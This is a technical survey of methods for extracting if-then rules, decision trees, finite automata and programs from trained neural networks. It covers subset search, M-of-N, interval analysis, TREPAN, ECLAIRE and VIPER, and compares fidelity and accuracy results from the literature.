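# Extracting Automata, Rules and Programs from Trained Neural Networks

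## Rules, automata and programs as descriptions of a network

Extraction means producing a symbolic description of what a trained neural network computes, such as a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, a finite automaton or a program. A network learns from examples by adjusting a large collection of numbers. Those numbers determine how it answers every input, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. Researchers have been trying to translate them into a readable form since the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on methods for feedforward networks alone and dated the first method to 1988.

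### What a trained network is

A network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and produces an output that depends on the total. In the simplest case, the unit outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a unit has three inputs that record whether a patient has a fever, has a cough and has had a flu vaccine, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights are 2, 2 and −3, and the threshold is 3. An unvaccinated patient with both symptoms gives a total of 4, so the unit outputs 1. It outputs 0 in every other case, because either symptom alone gives only 2 and vaccination lowers the total for both symptoms to 1.

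Most networks use smoother units than this, such as the sigmoid unit, whose output climbs gradually from 0 to 1 as the total rises. Training begins with arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a set of examples. Nobody decides during training what a particular unit should stand for, so there is no record of its meaning to look up afterwards.

A feedforward network takes an input of fixed size, such as thirteen measurements from a patient's record, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer's outputs go only to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

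A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step it computes a new list of numbers, the state vector, from the previous state vector and the incoming symbol. Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998), in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Nets*, trained such networks to predict the category (verb, article and so on) of the next word in a text from the category of the current word. The state vector was the network's only record of the earlier words, so it had to hold any information about them that helped the prediction.

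A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes the whole sequence together and keeps a separate vector for each position. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information to a position from other positions (in most language models, only from earlier ones), in proportions that the network computes from the vectors themselves. A small feedforward network then updates the vector at each position. No single state vector summarizes the sequence so far, which is one reason methods for recurrent networks cannot be applied to transformers unchanged.

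### The four kinds of description

An if-then rule states conditions and a conclusion. The rule for the flu unit above is IF fever AND cough AND NOT vaccinated THEN flu. This rule is exact because it gives the same answer as the unit on all eight possible inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most extraction methods take yes-or-no inputs like these, or at least inputs with a few named values, and that continuous measurements usually must be divided into ranges first. A common shorthand is the m-of-n rule, whose condition holds when at least m of n listed conditions hold. For example, "at least 2 of fever, cough, headache" replaces three separate rules, one for each pair of symptoms.

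A decision tree arranges the conditions as a series of questions. For the same unit, the first question is whether the patient is vaccinated. If so, the answer is "no flu". If not, the next question is whether the patient has a fever. Without a fever, the answer is "no flu"; with one, the answer is "flu" if the patient also has a cough and "no flu" otherwise. Each path from the first question to an answer is one if-then rule.

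Rules and trees suit inputs of fixed size. For sequences, the usual target is a finite-state machine, and *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) describes extraction from recurrent networks as mostly building such machines. The basic type is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has finitely many states. It moves between them by a fixed table as it reads symbols, then accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. The DFA below tests parity by accepting exactly those strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s.

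| State | Next state on reading 0 | Next state on reading 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | accept |
| Odd | Odd | Even | reject |

On the string 1011, the machine goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and finishes in Odd. It correctly rejects the string, which has three 1s.

A program is a list of instructions in a programming language. In Python, parity takes a few lines:

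```
def even_ones(bits):
    even = True
    for b in bits:
        if b == 1:
            even = not even
    return even
```

Here the program only restates the automaton, with the variable `even` replacing the two states. But programs can do more than automata. A program with a counter can check whether a string of any length has as many 0s as 1s. No DFA can do this, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit and a DFA has only finitely many states to record it.

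The choice of form strongly affects how readable the result is. For parity on strings of exactly ten bits, describing the "even" strings takes 512 if-then rules with ten conditions each, and a decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,024 endpoints. The two-state table covers the same strings and every longer one. A large rule set may therefore mean that the network does something complicated, or only that rules were a poor way to describe it.

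### Looking inside, or only asking

By the mid-1990s the methods had multiplied and were hard to compare. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) introduced a scheme for classifying them in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, the scheme sorts methods by the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, whether it needs a special network design or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it requires. Most later surveys have followed this scheme, mostly using the criterion of internal structure.

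A decompositional method works from the network's weights and internal units. In its classic form, it finds rules for each hidden and output unit, then chains them together until they run from the inputs to the final answer. This requires treating every unit as either on or off. That works for the flu unit, but if a sigmoid unit often has values near 0.5, the extracted rules will behave differently from the network.

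A pedagogical method uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs and ignores its internals. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* does this with TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree. They point out that TREPAN doesn't depend on the classifier being a neural network, which makes it more general. However, the method has evidence only about the inputs it tried.

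Mixed methods, called "eclectic" in the 1995 scheme, use some knowledge of the weights or the architecture "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm" (1995 survey, quoted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, 2018). DEDEC, for example, uses the weights to rank the inputs by importance and then learns rules from only the important ones, according to Duch's lecture notes, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*.

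Automata fit poorly into this scheme because a method that extracts a DFA typically looks at the state vector as a whole and never writes a rule for any single unit. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) therefore added another class, "compositional", mostly for such methods. If "decompositional" just means working from weights and internal units, these methods already belong in that class, and the extra one is mostly unnecessary.

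### Fidelity and accuracy

The 1995 scheme uses four measures of the quality of extracted rules, which Zhou (2004) defines in *Rule Extraction*. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the percentage on which the rules and the network give the same classification. Consistency means that rules from different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. These counts are a weak measure of how understandable the rules are. Craven and Shavlik, who count the nodes and symbols in their trees, concede that comprehensibility is hard to measure.

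Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 inputs into two classes and gets 900 right. If a rule set agrees with the network on 950 of the 1,000 inputs, its fidelity is 95%. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the 50 disagreements are on inputs the network got right.

The rules contradict the network on 50 inputs. Because there are only two classes, either the rules or the network must be right on each of these. The rules are therefore right on 850 inputs if all 50 disagreements are among the 900 inputs that the network got right, and on 950 if all 50 are among its 100 mistakes. Any even number in between is also possible. The accuracy is settled only at 100% fidelity, when the rules get exactly 900 inputs right and repeat all of the network's mistakes.

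Real measurements also show that similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. One of Craven and Shavlik's tasks was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA at which the reading of a gene begins. The networks were right on 90.6% of test examples and the extracted trees on 87.6%, but fidelity was only 85.7%, so tree and network disagreed on about one example in seven. On a little under 9% of the examples the trees were wrong and the networks right, and on a little under 6% the reverse was true. On a heart-disease task, accuracy was lower, at 84.5% for the networks and 81.8% for the trees, but fidelity was 94.1%. The heart-disease trees are therefore a more reliable description of what their networks were doing, despite their lower accuracy.

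Zhou pointed out that when a network errs on some input, a rule for that input must either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. He argued that researchers had been using one name for two different goals. If the aim is an accurate and readable classifier, and the network is only a means of producing it, the assessment should ignore fidelity. If the aim is to understand the network, the assessment should ignore accuracy, and rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they cannot be showing how it works.

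Judging extracted rules by their fidelity to the network seems right, and it clears up many confusing results in older papers, which treated rules that outperformed the network as a clear success even though such rules must disagree with it on some inputs. But fidelity is a percentage over a particular set of inputs, usually a test set that resembles the training data, so a high score doesn't show that the rules match the network on other inputs. Proving agreement on every possible input is much harder.

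### Why people wanted descriptions

The earliest and most common reason for extracting these descriptions was to explain a network's decisions. Andrews and colleagues warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without such explanations. Craven and Shavlik argued that designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can rely on it. They also argued for extracting a readable model from a network rather than training a decision tree directly on the data, because networks generalise better on many problems. On the heart-disease data, a standard tree learner, C4.5, reached 71.0% accuracy, more than ten points below the tree extracted from the network. The data set has only 303 patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the networks were more accurate than C4.5 on all four tasks in the paper.

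A second use, mentioned in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, is to check whether a network's overall logic is what its makers expected. If the rules extracted from a flu network depend on which clinic the patient visited, something is wrong with the training data, and a test-set score might never reveal it.

People also hoped to learn about the world from the extracted rules. Expert systems, the dominant form of applied AI in the 1980s, ran on rules that engineers had to draw out of human specialists, and *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes networks as a way around that bottleneck. One of its examples is a network that Bochereau and Bourgine trained to make the opening bid in bridge. Four of the network's hidden units each specialised in one suit, and another responded to the number of points in the hand, which is roughly how human players assess their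 cards. Both of the measures above matter when rules are used for discovery, because even a rule that matches the network perfectly is only a hypothesis about bridge or medicine if the network is wrong a tenth of the time.

This line of work is usually traced to Stephen Gallant's "connectionist expert systems" of 1988. Baron describes a medical network with layers for symptoms, diseases and treatments that could produce an if-then rule to justify a conclusion, and doctors judged the rules "reasonable". Within a few years researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks, and TREPAN followed in the mid-1990s. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that work on feedforward networks then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had faded, and picked up again in recent years along with the wider concern for interpretability. Researchers studying recurrent networks moved on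 to automata learned by querying the network and to weighted automata, which assign each sequence a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. Between 2024 and 2026 researchers turned to extracting programs, recovering Python code from small networks and, for transformers, programs in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

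## If-then rules read from the weights of feedforward networks

The flu unit has only three inputs, so a person can work out its rule by hand. The earliest decompositional methods automated this. For each hidden and output unit, they searched for sets of inputs that make the unit fire whatever the other inputs are, and turned each set into a rule.

### Subset search

Gallant's medical network already used a version of this idea to justify single conclusions. According to Baron, the program listed the known facts that supported a conclusion, sorted them by weight, and added them to a rule until their weights outweighed everything left out. Saito and Nakano (1988) and then Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, looked for general rules instead. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call both of these methods "subset"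 algorithms.

The search treats every unit as either on or off, so each input contributes its full weight or nothing. It only has to find which combinations of weights add up to more than the threshold.

Take a unit with four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d, whose weights are 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 0.2. It fires when the total exceeds 6. No single weight is that large, so the search moves on to pairs. The pair ab gives 8.0, ac gives 8.1 and bc gives 7.9, while no pair that includes d gets above 4.3. Every set of three inputs also exceeds 6, but each of these contains one of the successful pairs, so the search discards them as redundant. Three rules remain:

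- IF a AND b THEN the unit fires.
- IF a AND c THEN the unit fires.
- IF b AND c THEN the unit fires.

If some weights are negative, the search needs a second stage. After finding a set of positively weighted inputs whose total exceeds the threshold, it looks for negatively weighted inputs that could pull the total back below the threshold. The rule must require those inputs to be false, which is why the flu rule includes NOT vaccinated. Since no unit has an output below zero, an input with a negative weight can only appear in a rule with a NOT, and one with a positive weight can only appear without it, which cuts the search considerably. Fu's algorithm, KT, also produced "disconfirming" rules, which give conditions for rejecting a conclusion.

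The number of sets can be very large. If a unit has 20 equally weighted inputs and fires when at least ten are on, each choice of ten inputs is a separate rule, which gives 184,756 rules with ten conditions each. Fu described KT as efficient and reported success at detecting wind shear with infrared sensors, but *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, a 2020 survey, describes KT's running time as exponential and rules it out for deep networks.

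Everyone who implemented the search therefore limited it. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but, according to Towell and Shavlik, still got more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs. Such a limit can also exclude correct rules. A search limited to four conditions would find no rules at all for the 20-input unit above.

### M-of-N rules

Together, the 184,756 rules for that unit are equivalent to a single condition, that at least ten of the 20 inputs be on. Towell and Shavlik noticed the same pattern in the output of their own subset program and designed a method, M-of-N, that looks for such rules directly. It treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so it only needs to count how many are on.

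The extraction method was applied to networks built by a program called KBANN. KBANN took a set of rough rules from a textbook or an expert and built a network that gave the same answers, with a named unit for each conclusion in the rules. It also added weak links so that training could bring in inputs the rules had left out. Training on real examples then corrected the network. The extraction method relies on the units keeping roughly their original meanings, because the extracted rules use the units' original names.

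The method has six steps, shown here on the unit with inputs a, b, c and d:

1. Group links with similar weights. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. The weights 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 form one group, and 0.2 stays by itself.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average. The inputs a, b and c now all have a weight of 4.0.
3. Drop the groups that make no difference. The first group can contribute 0, 4, 8 or 12. Adding 0.2 to any of these never carries the total past 6, so d goes.
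4. Re-fit the thresholds. The program freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds (the "biases"), with a steeper sigmoid that brings the units closer to on or off. Here 6 already lies between 4 and 8, so nothing needs to change.
5. Write the unit as a weighted rule. It fires if 4.0 times the number of true inputs among a, b and c exceeds 6.
6. Remove the arithmetic where possible. The result is "at least 2 of a, b, c".

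A unit with several groups can require more than one rule. In one of the paper's examples, a unit fires if 5.1 times the number of true inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. That becomes three rules: the unit fires if at least two of the first group are true, or one of the first and two of the second, or all of X, Y and Z. If a unit would require more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted sum.

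The M-of-N rule is exact for the small unit, but in general the method only approximates the network. Averaging changes the weights, and when arithmetic alone can't rule out a group, step 3 uses a looser test on the training examples. It sets the group's contribution to zero and drops the group if this never switches the unit on or off. The test therefore also drops groups that matter only for inputs outside the training set. But the method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while that of subset search grows exponentially.

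### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two problems from molecular biology. One was promoter recognition, the task that Craven and Shavlik later used for TREPAN. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and the network had four input units per letter. The 14 starting rules, taken from the biological literature, classified none of the 106 sequences as promoters. The other problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the stretches of DNA that a cell keeps and those it cuts out when it makes a protein. For this they used 1,000 sequences of 60 letters and 21 textbook rules, which were right 61% of the time.

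They measured accuracy with tenfold cross-validation, repeated ten times. Each repetition splits the examples into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were statistically significantly more accurate than the subset rules, C4.5's rules and those of EITHER, a program that repairs the starting rules without a network. The M-of-N rules were not significantly less accurate than the networks. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, C4.5's rules and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the subset rules were much less accurate.

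Fidelity they measured on the training examples:

| Task | Method | Overall agreement with the network | Agreement where the network was right | Agreement where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | Subset | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | Subset | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The 99% is probably a mistake, because an overall rate has to lie between the two rates it combines. The last column shows that the M-of-N rules reproduced only a tenth to a third of the networks' errors, so they are a poor guide to why the networks made those errors.

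Subset search extracted far more rules than M-of-N. Even with a cap on how many rules it could find, it gave 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. M-of-N extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links. Five of the nine are still weighted sums, which aren't easy to read. One of the simpler rules requires at least three of five particular letters at fixed places in the sequence. None of the nine uses the starting rules about the twist of the DNA helix, which EITHER also dropped. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that those rules matter less than biologists had thought.

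*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* mentions earlier tests in which the M-of-N rules beat the networks on unseen examples. The advantage was no longer statistically significant after the training was changed to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit accidents of its training examples. The paper explains the advantage by suggesting that extraction removes many weak links, which account for much of the overfitting. In support, it reports that accuracy fell less between training examples and unseen ones for the M-of-N rules than for the networks.

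They also tried the artificial "MONKS" tasks, whose correct answers are known, and deliberately damaged the starting rules before building the network. For the first task, M-of-N recovered the correct rules exactly in four of five damaged versions. For the second, the network itself failed to learn in seven of 15 versions, and extraction rarely helped there.

M-of-N's main limitation is that it needs a network built from rules. In a network that starts from random weights, the hidden units have no names and the weights may not fall into groups. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, worked with ordinary networks by simplifying them first. They pruned connections as long as the network stayed accurate, then clustered the output values of each remaining hidden unit. A unit whose outputs cluster around 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 then has three possible values,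 and with few units left, listing every combination is practical. They reported rules about as accurate and as numerous as those of decision trees. But the rules describe the pruned network, which may differ from the original.

### Proving a rule with intervals

Unlike these methods, validity interval analysis guarantees that a rule holds for the original network. Thrun presented it in 1995 in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. It proves rules of the form "if every input lies in a given range, the answer is C" by contradiction. The program assumes that the inputs are in their ranges and that the answer is not C, then checks whether both can be true.

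The four-input unit can serve as an example if its inputs can now take any value from 0 to 1. The candidate rule is that the unit fires whenever a and b are both at least 0.8. Working forwards from those inputs, we get a smallest possible total of 0.8 × 4.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 6.4, which exceeds the threshold of 6, so the unit must fire. Working backwards from the assumption that the unit is off gives the same result. The total is then at most 6, and a contributes at least 3.28, so b can be at most 2.72 / 3.9, or about 0.70. That contradicts the condition that b is at least 0.8, so the rule is true for every input in the range.

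In a network with several layers, the program gives every unit an interval of possible outputs. The forward phase narrows the intervals of each layer using the layer before it, and the backward phase narrows them using the layer after it. Both phases use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints. The program repeats both phases until an interval becomes empty, which proves the rule, or until the intervals stop shrinking. If they stop shrinking without any becoming empty, the rule is unproven but may still be true. Refuting it requires an input on which it fails or a proof of the opposite rule.

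A separate step has to produce the candidate rules. Thrun started from a single input vector and gradually widened the range around each value for as long as the proof succeeded. Saito and Nakano had also grown ranges around training examples, in a separate method that Baron describes, but they varied one input variable while holding the others fixed, so the network could still give a different answer when several variables changed together.

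Thrun's test case was a network with five hidden units that predicted the position of a robot arm. The rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. One rule put upper limits on just two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all configurations. Coverage then grew slowly. The first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the space, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe angles is curved, so no finite number of box-shaped rules can completely fill the space next to it.

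The method therefore guarantees that its rules are correct without needing named units or on-off outputs, but it takes a lot of computation and produces many rules. It also misses some true rules because it treats each layer separately, which makes the intervals wider than they should be. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact, and Golea proved in 1996 that finding the smallest such set is intractable in the worst case.

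### Deeper networks

Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed were for networks with at most three hidden layers. In deeper networks, explaining a late unit in terms of the inputs requires several levels of nested rules. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes this as impractical for a whole network, although simple rules described some individual layers well in its experiments.

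DeepRED, which Zilke and colleagues published in 2016, tries to extract rules through every layer, from the network's output back to its inputs. It first fits decision trees that predict the network's answer from the values in the last hidden layer, and reads rules off them. A condition in such a rule might be that hidden unit 5 exceeds 0.4. DeepRED then fits another tree to predict from the previous layer whether that condition holds, replaces the condition with the new rules, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. These substitutions multiply the number of rules. If a rule has three conditions and each becomes four alternative rules, the result is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again.

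Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's values. For each of these rules, it then learns directly from the inputs when all the conditions hold together. A rule that needs four replacements adds four rules to the final set, however many conditions it had. The final set combines the rules from all layers, and their majority vote gives the prediction.

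They compared ECLAIRE with their own version of DeepRED, which uses a newer tree learner, and with rules that this learner fitted only to the network's outputs, as TREPAN does. Each cell below gives the average number of rules and the fidelity.

| Task (units in each hidden layer) | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE | Fitted to answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial XOR task (64, 32, 16) | 9,150; 88.1% | 87; 91.4% | 1; 53.0% |
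| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype (128, 16) | 4,141; 92.3% | 48; 94.7% | 22; 93.0% |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype (128, 16) | 599; 89.3% | 30; 89.4% | 13; 89.3% |
| MAGIC, particle physics (64, 32, 16) | 5,143; 81.0% | 396; 87.4% | 58; 85.4% |
| MiniBooNE, particle physics (128, 64, 32, 16, 8) | 263; 86.4% | 1,485; 94.6% | 151; 94.1% |
| Letter recognition (128, 64) | 16,203; 4.1% | 1,219; 55.7% | 468; 60.3% |

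ECLAIRE matches or beats the DeepRED variant on fidelity on every dataset, usually with far fewer rules. The variant has fewer rules on MiniBooNE, but only because the experimenters had to prune it heavily for it to finish within six hours on a laptop. On the letters dataset, the variant does about as well as random guessing among the 26 options.

Compared with the method in the last column, ECLAIRE gains at most two percentage points of fidelity on the four medical and physics tasks, with two to ten times as many rules, and it has lower fidelity on letters. Most of these results support El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who recommend methods that ignore a deep network's internals. The exception is the XOR task, where the correct answer depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is above 0.5, and neither input is informative without the other. A tree learner that considers one input at a time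 has no useful first split, whereas the network's hidden layers have already combined the two inputs.

The term "decompositional" also applies only loosely to ECLAIRE, which uses the values of the hidden units on a set of examples but does not examine the weights. Its rules are therefore statistical fits and are not guaranteed to hold for other inputs.

### Exact trees from ReLU networks

A decision tree can exactly reproduce a network of ReLUs (rectified linear units), a common type of network. A ReLU outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on, every remaining step is a weighted sum, so the network's output is a linear formula in the inputs. The tree can therefore test the units one by one and put the matching formula at the end of each path.

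Suppose a network has inputs x and y and two hidden ReLU units, with totals x + y − 1 and x − y. It answers "yes" if twice the first unit's output plus the second unit's output exceeds 1. The tree tests whether x + y > 1 and whether x > y, which leaves four cases:

| x + y > 1? | x > y? | The network answers "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3x + y > 3 |
| yes | no | x + y > 1.5 |
| no | yes | x − y > 1 |
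| no | no | never |

This tree gives the same output as the network on every input. The same procedure works for networks with more layers, because after the tests for one layer, the totals in the next layer are also linear formulas in x and y.

The difficulty is the tree's size, since each hidden unit can double the number of paths. A ReLU network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units has up to 2 to the power of 112 on-off patterns, or about 5 × 10³³. Many of these patterns can't occur because their conditions contradict each other, but with ten inputs, the first layer alone can divide the input space into as many as 184 billion regions. A trained network may have far fewer, and merging paths with the same answer makes the tree smaller still. The tests remain hard to read, though, because each one compares a weighted sum of all ten inputs with a threshold, and a single path can contain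 more than a hundred of them.

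## Decision trees and rule sets fitted to a network's answers

For larger networks, exact trees are too big to read and searches for rules take too long. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, Craven and Shavlik contrast such searches with TREPAN, which treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem.

A tree learner such as C4.5 normally trains on correctly labelled examples. TREPAN trains on examples labelled by the network, so the tree learns the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. The network can also label any number of new inputs, which helps when correctly labelled examples, such as records of diagnosed patients, are scarce.

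### Why fresh labels help

Each question in a tree divides the examples between its branches, so the lower questions are chosen using very few examples. Suppose we start with 384 patients and every question halves the group. After six questions, each branch has six patients. On one branch, the network's answer is "flu" for three patients and "no flu" for the other three, and the learner must choose its next question from 50 yes-or-no features.

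A feature that is unrelated to the network's answer and true of half of all patients still has a 1 in 32 chance of separating these six perfectly. If all 50 features are like this, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will do so. The learner cannot distinguish such a coincidence from a feature that the network uses. With 1,000 labelled patients at the same point in the tree, a perfect coincidence is practically impossible. TREPAN therefore generates another 994 patients who would follow the same path through the tree and runs the network on them to get their labels.

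### How TREPAN builds a tree

The program goes through these steps:

1. Label the training examples. It replaces the correct labels with the network's answers and starts with a tree that has a single endpoint.
2. Choose where to grow. For each endpoint, it multiplies the share of inputs that arrive there by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. If 40% of inputs reach an endpoint and fidelity there is 95%, the product is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If 10% reach another endpoint and fidelity is 70%, the product is 0.03, so the program expands that one first.
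3. Model the inputs that reach the chosen endpoint. It estimates how often each feature takes each value, using the training examples.
4. Draw fresh inputs and label them. It picks a random value for every feature from this model, subject to the answers already given on the path, and runs the network on the result.
5. Choose a test. It finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then tries to extend it to an M-of-N test by adding conditions one at a time. Each addition either keeps the required number the same or raises it by one.
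6. Stop. An endpoint stays as it is once a statistical test indicates that nearly all inputs there get the same answer. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit that the user sets.

The first published version considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test and allowed at most 15 tests per tree. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, raised the minimum to 10,000 inputs and the limit to 31 tests. His version also keeps every intermediate tree and returns the one with the highest fidelity on a separate set of examples.

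### What the trees achieved

Craven tested the later version on six tasks. Two were the heart disease and promoter tasks, and the other four were recognising DNA that codes for protein, placing the stress in English words (NETtalk), diagnosing faults on telephone lines, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. For the telephone task, TREPAN fitted a tree to the answers of a committee of 20 networks with about 10,800 weights and thresholds in total. The last two columns give the number of conditions in each tree, with "2 of fever, cough, headache" counted as three.

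| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Conditions, TREPAN | Conditions, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 105.5 | 7.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 26.3 | 35.0 |
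| Voting | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 29.7 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters or voting. Some of the advantage might come from M-of-N tests, which C4.5 lacks, so Craven also compared TREPAN with ID2-of-3+, which uses M-of-N tests but learns without a network. TREPAN was significantly more accurate than ID2-of-3+ on protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults. It was significantly less accurate on NETtalk, which Craven attributes mostly to the size limit. The network's labels therefore seem to help on at least some tasks.

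Craven also argued that his trees are generally as comprehensible as C4.5's. His trees have fewer conditions than C4.5's on three tasks and more on the other three. His promoter tree has fifteen times as many conditions as C4.5's and is 2.4 percentage points more accurate. Craven attributes its size to the promoter networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the sequence, which a small tree can't express.

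Craven then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the generated inputs, fidelity fell for heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. It hardly changed for voting or for protein coding, which already had 20,000 examples. For telephone faults it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. TREPAN draws each feature separately, but the features of a telephone line depend on one another, so many of the generated inputs were misleading. Craven had tried to capture some of these dependencies by re-estimating the input model at individual endpoints, but this made almost no difference on any task.

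Bastani, Kim and Bastani's *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a later method that draws its inputs from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data. A mixture can represent several typical kinds of input, so it preserves some of the dependencies that TREPAN loses. In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (2008), Dancey developed ExTree, another method related to TREPAN. In tests on 16 datasets, the trees his methods extracted had high fidelity to the networks and were more accurate than trees learned from the data.

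Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had built. One predicted movements in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree's prediction of whether the rate would rise or fall matched the network's on only about 80% of test days, and adding more tests after the first barely helped. The other network controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with just four tests chose the same action as the network, stop or continue, in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most of the disagreements came where the network's estimates for stopping and continuing were almost equal, so they probably mattered little.

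### Trees that play games and control machines

The elevator result suggests that fidelity is a poor measure for a controller, because it counts harmless and disastrous disagreements equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that takes this difference into account. VIPER extracts trees from the policies of neural networks, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The networks learned these policies by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. The main aim was to prove things about the policy, since software can check a tree much faster than a network.

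Copying a policy also raises a problem that classification doesn't have. One wrong move can take the tree into situations that the network never reached in its own games, where the tree has had no examples to learn from. An earlier method, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the tree play and recording what the network would have done in each situation. VIPER does the same but also weights the situations by importance:

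1. Run the network's policy for several games and record each situation with the network's action.
2. Give each situation a weight. This is the future reward that the network expects from its own choice, minus what it expects from the worst available action.
3. Draw a training set in which situations appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Let the new tree play, label the situations it reaches with the network's actions, add them to the data and go back to step 2.
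5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the tree that performs best.

In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, the expected future reward when the pole is upright might be 100 for pushing left and 99 for pushing right, which gives a weight of 1. When the pole is about to fall, the rewards might be 95 and 5, which gives a weight of 90. The dangerous situation then appears 90 times as often in the tree learner's training data.

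Bastani and colleagues also construct a case in which selecting a policy by ordinary fidelity gives the wrong one. A player moves along a row of positions, and the network's policy is to go left and turn off just before the end to reach a large reward. Always going left differs from this policy only at the turn, but earns nothing. The player would do better by always going right, which leads to a slightly smaller reward at the other end, even though this differs from the network's policy at almost every step.

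| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | What they verified about a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 | How far the inputs can change before the action does, in five situations |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Cart and pole | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, under simplified physics |
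| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

Without the weighting, DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score on Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. Checking the VIPER tree took under three seconds per situation. The researchers also ran Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, on a network trained on the same inputs as the tree. It took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the five situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

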